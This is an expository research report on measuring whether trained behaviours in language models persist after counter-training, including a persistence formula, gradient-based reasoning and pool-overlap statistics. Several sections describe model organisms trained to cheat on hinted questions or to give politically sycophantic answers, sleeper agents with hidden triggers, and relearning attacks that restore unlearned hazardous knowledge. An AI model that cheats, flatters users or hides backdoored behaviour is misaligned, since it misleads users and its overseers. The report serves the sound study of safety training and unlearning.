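# Keeping training, attack and evaluation questions separate when measuring whether a trained behaviour persists

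## The experiment and its three question pools

Persistence experiments measure how much of a language model's trained behaviour survives a later attempt to remove it. A company that trains a model to be candid about its limits, then lets customers retrain it on their own data, may want to know whether the model is still candid. It may also want to know whether further training has permanently removed a fault. In both cases, testers have to question the model at several stages, and the result depends a good deal on which questions they use at each stage.

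Suppose a researcher wants a model to admit when it is unsure. She collects a few hundred prompts (the text given to the model) and writes a response to each that admits uncertainty. For example, if asked when an obscure monastery was founded, the model should give its best guess and add that it could be off by a century. She then fine-tunes the model on these pairs, which means she continues its training on this small collection. This changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a response. Next, she tries to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning the model again, this time on prompts whose responses sound certain. This is counter-training, an attack that fine-tunes a model towards neutral or opposite responses. Before and after the attack, she asks the model the same set of questions about its confidence, such as "How sure are you of that date?", and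 calculates the share of responses that admit uncertainty.

Researchers have already carried out the parts of this experiment. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to make the fine-tuning data by sampling several answers to the same question from the model itself, measuring how far they agree, and adding hedges to match. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the whole sequence at OpenAI. They rewarded a model for fifteen traits, including expressing uncertainty, and then tried to steer it towards bad behaviour. The model resisted better than a comparable baseline, though they say more work is needed to isolate the sources of the effect.

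In much of the literature, researchers deliberately train a particular fault into a model so that they can study it. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory fruit fly. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, built one that cheats at multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contains a planted hint pointing to a wrong option, the model tends to pick that option.

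Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that researchers should check not only that the target behaviour has been installed, but also that the organism has kept its general abilities and still produces natural output. Checking abilities is just as necessary after the attack. One of the removal methods that He and colleagues tried cut the cheating rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 71.9% to 0.6%, but the model's accuracy on the hinted questions also dropped to 0.7%. The method had damaged the coherence of the model's responses, which would by itself lower the cheating rate.

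### The three pools

The experiment uses three pools of prompts. The researcher uses the training pool to train the behaviour into the model, then the attack pool to try to remove or override it. She uses the evaluation pool to score the behaviour before and after the attack.

He and colleagues split 4,003 multiple-choice questions by row number into three disjoint pools, meaning that no question appears in more than one. They trained the cheating model on rows 1 to 2000, used rows 2001 to 3000 to try to stop it cheating, and reserved rows 3001 to 4003 for evaluation. They used the first 200 evaluation questions for their main results.

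Instead of counter-training the model, the researcher could attack it without changing its weights. She could put an instruction before every evaluation question, telling the model to answer with complete assurance and never mention doubt. Her attack pool then consists of such instructions and any sample exchanges she includes to set the tone. A low score means something different under each attack, because removing the instruction restores the original model, whereas counter-training leaves a different one. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried both kinds of attack, using harmful prompts in one test and fine-tuning on inaccurate or unsafe medical responses in the other.

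### Persistence as a number

Persistence is the share of the trained-in behaviour left after the attack:

persistence = (after − base) / (before − base)

Here "before" and "after" are the rates of the behaviour before and after the attack, and "base" is the rate in the untrained model the researcher started from. Suppose the untrained model admits uncertainty in 10% of its responses, the fine-tuned model in 80%, and the counter-trained model in 45%. Training added 70 percentage points, of which 35 remain, so persistence is 35/70, or 50%.

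A base rate as low as 10% is plausible for this behaviour. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models hedged little and gave an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. But the rate varies with the model and the wording of the questions, so the researcher has to measure it on her own evaluation pool.

Subtracting the base rate ensures that a completely successful attack scores zero. Without the subtraction, she would divide 45 by 80 and report 56%, which is not far off. But if the attack removed all of the training's effect and returned the model to 10%, the simple ratio would still give 12.5% persistence. The error is larger when the base rate is higher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the larger of the two models that He and colleagues used, the untrained version already followed the planted hint in 26.1% of the relevant cases, compared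 with 70.3% for the organism. A perfect removal would therefore score 37% on the simple ratio. One real attack, a form of unlearning that pushes the model away from its own cheating responses, lowered the rate to 44.7%. That is 64% persistence by the simple ratio and 42% by the formula.

The formula also works for behaviours that training pushes down, because both differences change sign together. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) call it "preservation". They edited the weights of several models to stop them refusing harmful requests, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data to see whether refusal came back. In one model the refusal rate was 97% at the start, 8% after the edit and 63% after the fine-tuning, which leaves 38% of the edit's effect. Valid results can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Preservation is negative when fine-tuning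 pushes a model past its starting point, as in another model that ended up refusing slightly more often than it had originally (−0.04). It is above 1 when fine-tuning strengthens the edit's effect, as it did for one model in a separate test on the brevity of responses (1.22).

If training barely changed the behaviour, the denominator of the persistence score is tiny, so noise can change the score a lot. With a base of 10% and a before-rate of 15%, a two-point error in the after-rate moves persistence by 40 percentage points. The attack may also shift the behaviour in any model, trained or not, so anyone designing such an experiment should run the attack on the untrained model too. Glass and colleagues checked for this. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of their two kinds of further training, the edited models' responses averaged 59.4 tokens (a token is a word or a piece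 of one), for a preservation of 1.03. But the same training also shortened the unedited models' responses, from 107.8 tokens to 95.9. Compared with unedited models given the same training, the edited models' responses were about 37 tokens shorter, down from a gap of 47 before it, so a bit over three quarters of the effect survived.

### What one score can hide

Go back to the 50%. It is natural to read it as "the attack removed half of the behaviour", but the figure alone does not license that reading. The researcher would like to know three things:

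- Did the model learn to admit uncertainty in general?
- Did it memorise responses to particular prompts?
- Did the attack remove the behaviour, or did it only change the responses to those prompts?

If half of her evaluation questions had also been in the attack pool, counter-training might have lowered the rate from 80% to 10% on that half and left it at 80% on the other. The average would be 45%, as before, and persistence would again be 50%. Yet the model would have kept all of the behaviour on questions outside the attack pool. A model that had become half as candid about everything would get the same score.

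Three pools can overlap in three ways, and each overlap causes its own trouble.

- Training and attack: counter-training may do little more than reverse the responses that the model stored for those prompts, so the figure describes an attacker who holds the original training data and may not carry over to anyone else.
- Attack and evaluation: the researcher scores the model on questions for which she has just taught it the opposite response, and persistence comes out too low.
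- Training and evaluation: memorised responses count as evidence of a general behaviour, and if the attack used other prompts and left them alone, persistence comes out too high.

Overlap between the question pools is related to benchmark contamination, in which test questions get into a model's training data. Contamination involves only two sets of questions and usually makes the score too high, because the model has been trained on the answers, so readers know to discount the result. In a persistence experiment, overlap may make the figure too high or too low, and readers can't tell which unless they know which pools shared questions. Two overlaps in the same experiment can even cancel out, giving the researchers a plausible number for the wrong reasons.

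### The mirror-image experiment

Much of the evidence on these overlaps comes from machine unlearning, where researchers try to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, rather than train a behaviour into it. In a relearning attack, an attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on part of the removed material and checks whether the rest returns.

| | Persistence experiment | Relearning experiment |
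|---|---|---|
| First step | Train a behaviour in | Train knowledge out |
| Attack | Try to remove the behaviour | Try to restore the knowledge |
| Score | How much is left | How much has come back |
| If attack and evaluation share items | The behaviour looks more fragile than it is | The removal looks more superficial than it is |

In both columns, the shared items make the attack look more effective than it is. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from earlier work by Lynch and colleagues, who retrained an unlearned model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it questions about Harry Potter. The retraining text contained the answers to some of the questions, such as who Harry's friends are. The model could have learned those answers during retraining, so correct responses don't necessarily show that it had retained the old knowledge.

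Hu and colleagues therefore kept the two sets apart. They made a model unlearn a body of Harry Potter text and set aside every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" for evaluation. They then retrained the model on a sample of the remaining sentences and asked it questions whose answer was Hermione. When the unlearning was light, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. The name must still have been in the model's weights, since the retraining text did not contain it.

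Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this into a general test. They chose facts where knowing some does not help in guessing the others, had the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four fifths and tested it on the last fifth. For knowledge that models had picked up in their original training, accuracy on the last fifth returned to at least 88% of its level before unlearning. Deeb and Roger conclude that unlearning had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them. As a necessary control, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned the facts in one of the datasets, which consisted of invented people with random birth years. That model reached at most 31.2% accuracy, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

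The attacker may not need related material. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore what a model had known before the unlearning. They also found that, without any training, putting five worked examples in the prompt or rephrasing the question in simple ways could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

A persistence experiment differs from these relearning designs in two ways. In the relearning designs, the unlearning covers the facts in both the attack and evaluation pools, because the aim is to learn whether those particular facts are gone, so only those two pools have to be kept separate. A persistence experiment tests a general behaviour, which should appear on questions the model has never seen, so its training pool must also be separate from the evaluation pool. The scores differ too. The recovery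 rate that Deeb and Roger report divides one accuracy by another without subtracting a baseline, so on four-option questions a model that had lost every fact would still have a recovery rate of 25% or more.

The result most relevant to persistence concerns the invented birthdays, the only facts that Deeb and Roger had to put into the model themselves. They did this by fine-tuning, which is also how researchers usually install a behaviour. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate for those birthdays stayed below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they had only one dataset to go on. If they are right, further training can remove a fine-tuned behaviour more thoroughly than the 88% figure suggests.

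## How a model unlearns its own training prompts

If Deeb and Roger are right that further training easily reverses behaviour learned in fine-tuning, training on the original fine-tuning prompts should reverse it most easily. All prompts use the same weights, so training on one prompt also changes the responses to others, and changes them more when the prompts are more similar. An attack that reuses the training prompts should therefore remove more of the behaviour than an equally large attack with new prompts, and measured persistence should be lower. This holds exactly in a simple linear model but may not in a real network, where reuse could even make the behaviour look more persistent than it is.

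### One step of counter-training

The researcher who trained her model to admit uncertainty now counter-trains it. Call one of her attack prompts a, and the confident response that goes with it y′. Call one of her evaluation prompts e, and let y be a response to it that admits uncertainty. She takes one small training step to make y′ more likely after a. The step also changes how likely y is after e:

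change in log p(y|e) ≈ η ∇log p(y|e) · ∇log p(y′|a)

- p(y|e) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt e, and p(y′|a) is the same for the attack pair. Logarithms are convenient because a response's log-probability is the sum of those of its tokens.
- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
- ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. It is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the log-probability rises as that weight increases.
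- The dot multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

Each training step moves the weights by η∇log p(y′|a), the change that raises log p(y′|a) fastest for its size. When the step is small, any other quantity changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient with the step, which gives the formula. The error grows with the square of the step size, so the formula is accurate for one small step. A long attack consists of many such steps, and the gradients change after each one.

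The product is negative if the weight changes that make y′ more likely after prompt a also make y less likely after prompt e, which is what an attacker wants. It is near zero if the responses to the two prompts depend on different weights.

To see why the effect is strongest when a and e are the same prompt, take a model with only two possible responses, hedged and confident, and let training change only its last layer. Each prompt reaches that layer as a list of features, h. The formula then becomes

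change in log p(hedged|e) ≈ −2η (h_e · h_a) P_a (1 − P_e)

where P_a and P_e are the model's current probabilities of hedging on a and on e. The product h_e · h_a measures what the prompts have in common. When they are the same prompt, it equals the squared length of that prompt's feature list. No other prompt with a list of the same length can reach that value, and a prompt that shares no features with a is unaffected.

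P_a also affects how much the model learns. If the model already gives answer a confidently, it learns almost nothing from a confident response. Installation usually works best on the training prompts, so P_a tends to be highest there, and an attack that reuses those prompts takes larger steps.

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this kind of analysis to suggest why a fine-tuned model may answer one question with phrases or facts from the response to another. In the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren splits the change into three factors: the model's current probabilities on the observed example, the similarity between the observed and training examples, and the error on the training example. The same three factors appear in the two-response formula. Long responses complicate the algebra because each token depends on the ones before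 it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the decomposition to models that refuse harmless requests, avoids this problem by tracking only the first token.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that, to first order, training on one example changes the log-probability of another by as much as training on the second changes that of the first. An experimenter can therefore measure how strongly two pools affect each other in whichever direction is easier. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) uses gradient products to forecast which older examples a model will get wrong after an update. The exact calculation takes too much computation when training changes much of the network, because it needs a separate pass for every combination of output position and vocabulary entry. The paper therefore looks for a simpler model that can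 learn to make these forecasts.

The formula also covers gradient ascent, one of the suppression methods that He and colleagues tried. Gradient ascent flips the sign of the step, so using it on an organism's own training data roughly reverses the training.

### A linear example

The example below and its later variations are this report's own calculations. Each prompt has a feature of strength α that all prompts share and a feature of strength 1 that is unique to it. The model multiplies each feature's strength by a weight and adds the results to get a score, where 1 means the behaviour is fully present and 0 means it is absent. All weights start at zero.

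The feature product of two different prompts is α², and that of a prompt with itself is 1 + α². With α² = 0.1, these are 0.1 and 1.1, so a training step on one prompt changes that prompt's score eleven times as much as any other prompt's.

Gradient descent on squared error now fits n training prompts to a score of 1. All of them are in the same position, so each adds its own features to the weights in the same amount, c. A training prompt then scores c from its own feature and c × nα² from the shared one. Setting the sum to 1 gives c = 1/(1 + nα²). A fresh prompt has only the shared part to draw on, so its score is

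s = nα² / (1 + nα²)

With n = 20 and α² = 0.1, s = 2/3. The behaviour has generalised, but not completely, because a third of each training prompt's score comes from that prompt's own feature, which amounts to memorisation.

An attack then trains the model to output 0 on 20 prompts. If these are the training prompts, the output on each has to drop from 1 to 0, and gradient descent subtracts from the weights exactly what it added during training. Every weight returns to zero, so the model shows none of the behaviour on fresh prompts.

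If the attack prompts are new, they start at 2/3 and have to drop by only 2/3 to reach zero. Gradient descent therefore subtracts two thirds as much as the installation added, spread over the new prompts' features. Fresh prompts lose s × s = 4/9 and end at s(1 − s) = 2/9, a third of their starting value. The training prompts also lose 4/9 but end at 1 − s² = 5/9, because the attack did not change the features specific to them.

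| Prompts scored | Before the attack | After attacking with the training prompts | After attacking with 20 new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 1 | 0 | 5/9 |
| Fresh prompts | 2/3 | 0 | 2/9 |
| The 20 new attack prompts | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The untrained model scores 0, so persistence is the score after the attack divided by the score before it. After the attack with new prompts, a researcher could report persistence of 56%, 33% or 0% for the same model, depending on whether she scored it on the training pool, fresh prompts or the attack pool.

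Reusing the training prompts in the attack removes more of the behaviour from fresh prompts than using new ones does, because the training prompts start from a higher score. Their error is larger, so each of them changes the shared weight more. P_a played the same role in the two-response formula. Training prompts and new prompts share exactly the same amount with fresh prompts here, so overlap can't explain the difference. A larger attack with new prompts narrows the gap but never closes it. Forty new prompts leave fresh prompts with a fifth of the behaviour, and eighty leave them with a ninth.

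### When reuse makes a behaviour look tougher

The exact reversal depends on the features staying as they were during the installation, but a real network's features can change as it trains. Training might leave the model with a feature that distinguishes the training prompts, something like familiarity. The attack could then teach the model an exception, to respond confidently when that feature is present, and leave the general behaviour mostly unchanged.

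Suppose the twenty training prompts have a marker that no other prompt has, with squared strength 1, and that it appears only once the behaviour is in place. Counter-training on those prompts then brings the behaviour on them to 0 mainly through the marker. Fresh prompts drop only from 0.67 to 0.58, so they keep 87% of the behaviour, compared with 33% when the attack uses new prompts. A much weaker marker is enough to reverse the bias. At any squared strength above 0.075, which is less than that of the shared feature, reusing the training prompts leaves more of the behaviour on fresh prompts than attacking with new ones does.

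The timing matters because if the training prompts had shared a quirk from the start (all of them might ask about monasteries), the installation would have used it too. The behaviour would then have spread little to fresh prompts on other topics, and reusing the training prompts would still reverse it completely.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* cites a check by Ren and Sutherland, who found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned. This is evidence against a strong new marker, but weaker evidence against a modest one, because the similarity among training prompts has risen only from 0.1 to 0.175 at the turning point in the example.

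Reuse can also look weak because the new attack prompts resemble the evaluation prompts more closely than the training prompts do. This can happen when a researcher writes the new attack prompts and the evaluation prompts in the same week and the same style, but takes the training prompts from somewhere else. Suppose the new attack prompts and the evaluation prompts share a second feature, of squared strength 0.4, and both attacks stop after the same small number of steps. When reuse has left 74% of the behaviour on the evaluation prompts, the new prompts have left only 39%. If both attacks run to the end, however, reuse leaves nothing and the new prompts leave 9%.

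A researcher can tell these two explanations apart by scoring the model at several points during the attack. If the attack with new prompts is only faster, an attack that reuses the training prompts overtakes it later. If the model has learned an exception, the exception remains however long the attack continues.

### Narrow removal

Learned exceptions are a serious worry if training a behaviour away often removes it only on the prompts used in that training. Unlearning research has good evidence on whether this happens, though mostly for facts rather than behaviours.

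In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearn 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, then asked it about each fact in three ways. A direct question names the disaster and asks, for example, how many seconds after lift-off the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question supplies the fact and asks which shuttle it concerns. An indirect question identifies the disaster only through clues such as its date. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model did not reveal it under any rewording of the question.

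They ran each unlearning method twice, first with a question set adapted from an older benchmark and then with a broader set of their own, which contained direct and reverse questions. They did not train on their indirect questions in either run. The table gives the percentage of facts retained after unlearning with three of the methods. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the unwanted material in a random direction, NPO penalises the old answers, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the unwanted material with ordinary training on the rest.

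| | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| RMU, older questions | 4 | 80 | 100 |
| RMU, broader questions | 8 | 68 | 96 |
| NPO, older questions | 16 | 28 | 92 |
| NPO, broader questions | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| GradDiff, older questions | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| GradDiff, broader questions | 4 | 4 | 0 |

RMU comes close to teaching the model a pure exception. Tests with direct questions showed nearly complete removal, while tests with reverse questions showed none. Training on a broader range of questions hardly helped. With NPO, removal did not extend to reverse questions until the training set included some, and then it was complete. So whether a model learns an exception depends on the method as well as the prompts, and a result for one kind of attack does not carry over to another.

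In the same experiment, unlearning also lowered accuracy on questions it was not meant to affect. Peleg and colleagues asked questions that had the same form as the unlearned ones but were about something else, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres. After GradDiff with the older questions, accuracy on these same-form questions fell from 36% to 6%, and accuracy on general knowledge fell from 86% to 64%. We would expect this from the gradient formula, because the features that two prompts share may be a matter of wording, and a training step does not distinguish those from the features the experimenter cares about.

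Nag, Das and colleagues (*MPSelectTune*, 2026) varied the prompt format instead of the question. They wanted models to be able to predict a person's profession from a short biography, but not the person's gender. Their prompts contained two to five worked examples, chosen in one of three ways, which made twelve prompt types. In one test, they trained Llama 2 on half of the types and scored its gender predictions on the other half, where guessing would score 50%. The original model scored 93.4%.

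After unlearning with SKU, an existing gradient-based method, accuracy was 70.5% on the unseen prompt types, compared with an average of 65.6% when training and testing both covered all twelve types. If 50% accuracy means that no gender information is left, the share remaining rises from 36% to 47%. With Nag and colleagues' own first method, MPTune, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 58.0%, which they attribute to the prompt types that happened to be in the training half. The choice of training types could also explain some of SKU's rise. To test this, they would have to score the same six types after both kinds of training.

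After MPTune had trained on all twelve prompt types, accuracy still ranged from 49.6% to 72.1%, depending on the type used for scoring. Further training on only the type that leaked most lowered the highest accuracy on any type to 62.7%, and the average over all twelve from 61.6% to 55.6%. Further removal on one type had therefore carried over to others. However, the types differed only in the number and choice of worked examples, so the prompts already had a great deal in common.

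### Removal that spreads

Relearning can also spread to examples left out of the retraining. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built a toy classifier that had to pick out several clusters of points. They divided the clusters into sets A and B, unlearned both, and then retrained on B alone. This raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. In a tiny language model with three tokens, the same procedure raised accuracy on A from 33% to 76%, compared with 91% before unlearning.

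They explain this with a mechanism they call an inhibitor, which suppresses the unlearned material. When a model unlearns A and B together, it can use one inhibitor for both, and retraining on B then switches it off for A as well. This effect is stronger when A and B share more features. In the toy classifier, A came back more easily when Qian and colleagues scattered the clusters so that the sets lay close together than when they kept each set in its own region.

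Hu and colleagues found the same dependence on shared content in a simplified setting, where the more strongly the data linked two keywords, the more readily retraining on one recovered the other. They also ran a version of their Hermione test on invented authors, keeping one book per author out of the retraining. The attack's success dropped at every depth of unlearning once retraining went past 40 steps, so a longer attack does not always have a larger effect on held-out questions. Comparing two attack pools at only one stopping point could therefore mislead.

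Qian and colleagues then tried to stop the spread with a method that in effect produces exceptions. They first had the model unlearn A while practising B, so that it could not use a shared inhibitor, and then had it unlearn both. In the toy classifier, retraining on B then restored A to only 30%, but retraining on A still restored B to 96%. They found a similar one-way barrier in Zephyr-7B, a conventional language model, when they combined the procedure with RMU.

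For persistence, this suggests that reusing training prompts is likely to backfire when the attack data contains a contrast. The model learned to treat A differently because its training data paired A with one response and B with the opposite. Plain counter-training on reused prompts has no such contrast, since every example trains the model to be confident. But attackers often mix in other data to protect the model's general abilities. If that data includes new prompts on which the model still expresses uncertainty, the training rewards the model for telling the two groups apart.

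The closest test on a behaviour, rather than a set of facts, is a small experiment with a politically sycophantic model organism. Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 300 multiple-choice political questions from users who described themselves as clearly liberal or clearly conservative. They also gave it a system prompt (a standing instruction) to share conservative views only with users it was certain were conservative. The organism gave each group the answers that group would like, with a probability above 99%. The researchers then counter-trained it towards liberal answers.

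The first attack used 16 prompts from clearly conservative users, repeated for 20 rounds. On other prompts of the same kind, liberal answers rose from almost none to about 76%. The second attack started again with 16 prompts from users who only hinted at conservative views by mentioning that they liked guns. Many of these users, including professors and wildlife researchers, sounded quite liberal. These prompts resembled the evaluation prompts less, yet liberal answers to clearly conservative users reached 85%, and 99% when the attack used 800 prompts of this second kind.

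Training on a narrow attack pool therefore also removed the behaviour on a clearly different kind of prompt, rather than teaching the model an exception for gun owners. An attack pool that more closely resembled the evaluation pool did not make the attack stronger, though a nine-point gap between single runs is weak evidence. After training on the subtle prompts, the model also tended to describe clearly conservative users as liberal. It seems to have lost some of its ability to tell the groups apart, which every sycophantic answer relied on, and this may partly explain why the removal spread. The researchers are not very confident in their measurement of these descriptions, which they obtained by writing the start of a sentence about the user's politics for the model to complete.

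They also trained the organism on 2,400 prompts from clearly liberal users, to whom it already gave liberal answers. By the two-response formula, this should have little effect because the model has almost nothing left to learn from such prompts. At a low learning rate (1e-6), conservative answers to conservative users fell by only 5 percentage points. At three times that rate they fell by 19.8 points, and at ten times by 57.7 or 88.5, depending on the organism's random seed. In the 88.5-point run, much of the fall seems to have come from a sudden jump in the training error around step 60, and a formula for small steps does not apply to such a jump. The two seeds also differed by 31 points, nearly as much as the entire 33-point effect of reuse in the linear example, so a real comparison of attack pools would need many repeated runs.

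A model with 4 billion parameters may also be easier to retrain than a large one. Earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models that behave badly when a hidden trigger appears. The bad behaviour sometimes survived attempts to remove it, but it did not survive reinforcement learning in models under 52 billion parameters.

Further training can remove a behaviour even when the data has no obvious connection to it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes further training of two aligned versions of Qwen3-32B on harmless, unrelated material. The version that had gone through only ordinary alignment fine-tuning lost, at its lowest point, 88% of the difference the fine-tuning had made, for a persistence of 12%. The other version, which had an additional stage of training before the fine-tuning, lost 39%. The models' accuracy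 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, recovered during the same training, so general damage does not explain the loss. An attack pool that shares no prompts with the training pool can therefore still remove most of the behaviour, leaving little for reused prompts to remove.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares an attack that reuses the training prompts with an equally large attack that uses new prompts of the same kind. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They had models unlearn a body of text, then retrained them on one of three datasets of equal size: the unlearned text itself, other text from the same field, or unrelated text. The models recovered with the fewest samples when retrained on the unlearned text. In a simpler test with Yi-6B, one pass through that text brought accuracy on it back to about 77% after two of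 the unlearning methods, compared with 78.9% before unlearning.

This result agrees with the gradient account, but it doesn't isolate the effect of overlap between training and attack. Xu and colleagues scored recovery on the unlearned text, so the attack that reused this text also trained on the evaluation items. The reused text was also on the same subject as the evaluation, unlike the unrelated text. Recovery could have been faster because of the overlap with training, the overlap with evaluation or the shared subject.

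A short search turned up no experiment that varies only the overlap between the training and attack pools. The claim that reuse lowers persistence therefore rests on the gradient formula and the linear example. The evidence that removal often spreads makes a learned exception less likely, but RMU's results show that such an exception is possible.

The experiment would be fairly simple. The researcher randomly divides a large set of prompts into A, B and C. She trains the behaviour on A, then makes two copies of the model and counter-trains one on A and the other on B, using the same response style and settings. She scores both copies on C at several points during counter-training, then repeats the experiment with A and B swapped and with several random seeds. Because the split is random, A and B differ only by chance in how closely they resemble C. If the linear example is a good guide, the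 copy counter-trained on A will show less of the behaviour on C throughout. If the model has learned an exception for the prompts in A, that copy's score on A will drop to zero while its score on C stays high.

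## How far an overlap distorts the persistence figure

Accidental overlaps are usually partial. A researcher who draws her three pools from the same few sources might discover, after the attack, that 40 of her 200 evaluation prompts were also in one of the other pools. She can estimate the error with simple arithmetic, or drop the 40 prompts and accept a slightly noisier result. Neither remedy works if the training and attack pools shared prompts, because the overlap changed the attack itself, and she has to run it again.

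### When evaluation prompts appear in another pool

Let q be the fraction of the evaluation pool that also appears in another pool. Then

measured persistence = (1 − q) × clean value + q × contaminated value

The clean value is persistence on prompts that appear only in the evaluation pool, and the contaminated value is persistence on the shared prompts. The error is q times the difference between the two values.

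Suppose the clean value is 60% and 40 of the 200 prompts are shared, so q is 0.2. If the 40 were in the attack pool, the attack has trained the model to answer them confidently, and persistence on them may be only 5%. The researcher would report 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 5 = 49%, which is 11 points too low. If they were in the training pool and the attack used other prompts, persistence on them might stay at 90% because the model memorised its responses. The researcher would report 48 + 18 = 66%, which is 6 points too high. If 24 prompts were shared with the attack pool and another 44 with the training pool, the two errors would cancel exactly.

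The formula is exact only if training increased the behaviour equally on the shared prompts and the others. Persistence is calculated as a fraction of that increase, so prompts with a larger increase get more weight. If the untrained model admits uncertainty on 10% of both kinds of prompt, and the fine-tuned model does so on 100% of the memorised prompts but only 80% of the rest, the 40 memorised prompts get 24% of the weight instead of 20%. The reported figure then rises from 66% to just over 67%.

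A reader of a published study who knows how many prompts were shared, but not how the model scored on them, can still put limits on the clean value. Suppose the reported persistence is 49% and a fifth of the prompts were shared. Persistence on the shared prompts must be between 0% and 100%, so the clean value is between 36% and 61%. If the overlap was with the attack pool, the clean value was probably at least 49%.

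### Is the error larger than the noise?

Even a clean set of 200 prompts is only a sample of the questions the researcher could have asked. In the simplest case, the untrained model never shows the behaviour and the fine-tuned model always does, so persistence is the share of the 200 prompts on which the behaviour survived. If the true persistence is 60%, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured share and its long-run value, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. About 95% of samples would give a figure within 7 points of 60%.

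The 11-point error is therefore over three times the standard error, while the 6-point error is less than twice it. A clean study could have produced 66% by chance. The smaller error still matters because a larger sample wouldn't remove it. With 2,000 prompts the standard error would shrink to 1.1 points, but if a fifth of them were shared, the result would still be 6 points too high. Averaging several studies with the same overlap wouldn't help either, since they would all be wrong in the same direction.

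Dropping the 40 prompts leaves 160 and raises the standard error from 3.5 points to 3.9. This increase is small compared with the error of 6 or 11 points that dropping them removes. Keeping them would give a more accurate estimate only if persistence on them were within about 9 points of the clean value.

The researcher should drop prompts because they overlap, not because of how the model scored on them, since choosing questions after seeing the results creates another bias. She should also check which topics the dropped prompts cover. If all 40 were about monasteries, she can't use the remaining 160 to find out whether the model is still candid about monasteries. The score on the dropped prompts is worth publishing too. In the training-pool case, the 30-point gap between the shared prompts and the rest is about five times its standard error, which would be good evidence of memorisation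 if the two groups were otherwise alike.

In practice the noise is larger than 3.5 points. If the untrained model admits uncertainty on 10% of the prompts and the fine-tuned model on 80%, training changed the response on only 140 of the 200. The standard error of persistence is then about 4.1 points, assuming the attack removes only admissions that training added. It would be 5.7 points if she used a different set of 200 prompts for each of the three measurements, so she should use the same prompts every time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question whenever practical, because the same questions tend to be easy or hard for different models.

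*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model scores, points out that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error. Five responses to each of the 200 prompts make 1,000 responses, for which the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.5 points. But if the model responds to a given prompt the same way every time, the true figure is still 3.5 points.

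Rewordings cause the same problem. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) discusses a correction that adds a term for the correlation between the scores of related questions. If the 200 prompts are 40 questions in five wordings each, and the scores of any two wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 6 points. The training-pool error would then be no larger than the noise in a single study.

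### When the attack itself has changed

If training prompts got into the attack pool, every evaluation score is affected, because the attack changed weights that the model uses for every response. The researcher therefore can't correct the persistence figure by dropping some of the evaluation prompts. In the linear example, an attack with ten training prompts and ten new ones leaves 17% of the behaviour on every fresh prompt, compared with 33% after an attack with twenty new prompts.

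A relearning attack can restore accuracy on questions it did not use. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used RMU to make Llama-3.1-8B unlearn a set of questions about hacking. Following Deeb and Roger's test, they then retrained the model on four fifths of the questions and held out the rest. Unlearning had lowered accuracy on the held-out questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining raised it to 54.6%, undoing about 90% of the loss.

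Xiao and colleagues attribute this to a few directions in the model's internal activations that vary a great deal from prompt to prompt and that many prompts share. Unlearning changes the model mostly along these directions, and relearning reverses those changes first. In their simplified theory, the fraction recovered along a direction after T training steps is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. By the time an attack has undone 95% of the change along one direction, it has undone only 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The theory assumes that the attack data has the same main directions as the unlearned material, which is more likely for prompts of the same kind than for unrelated text.

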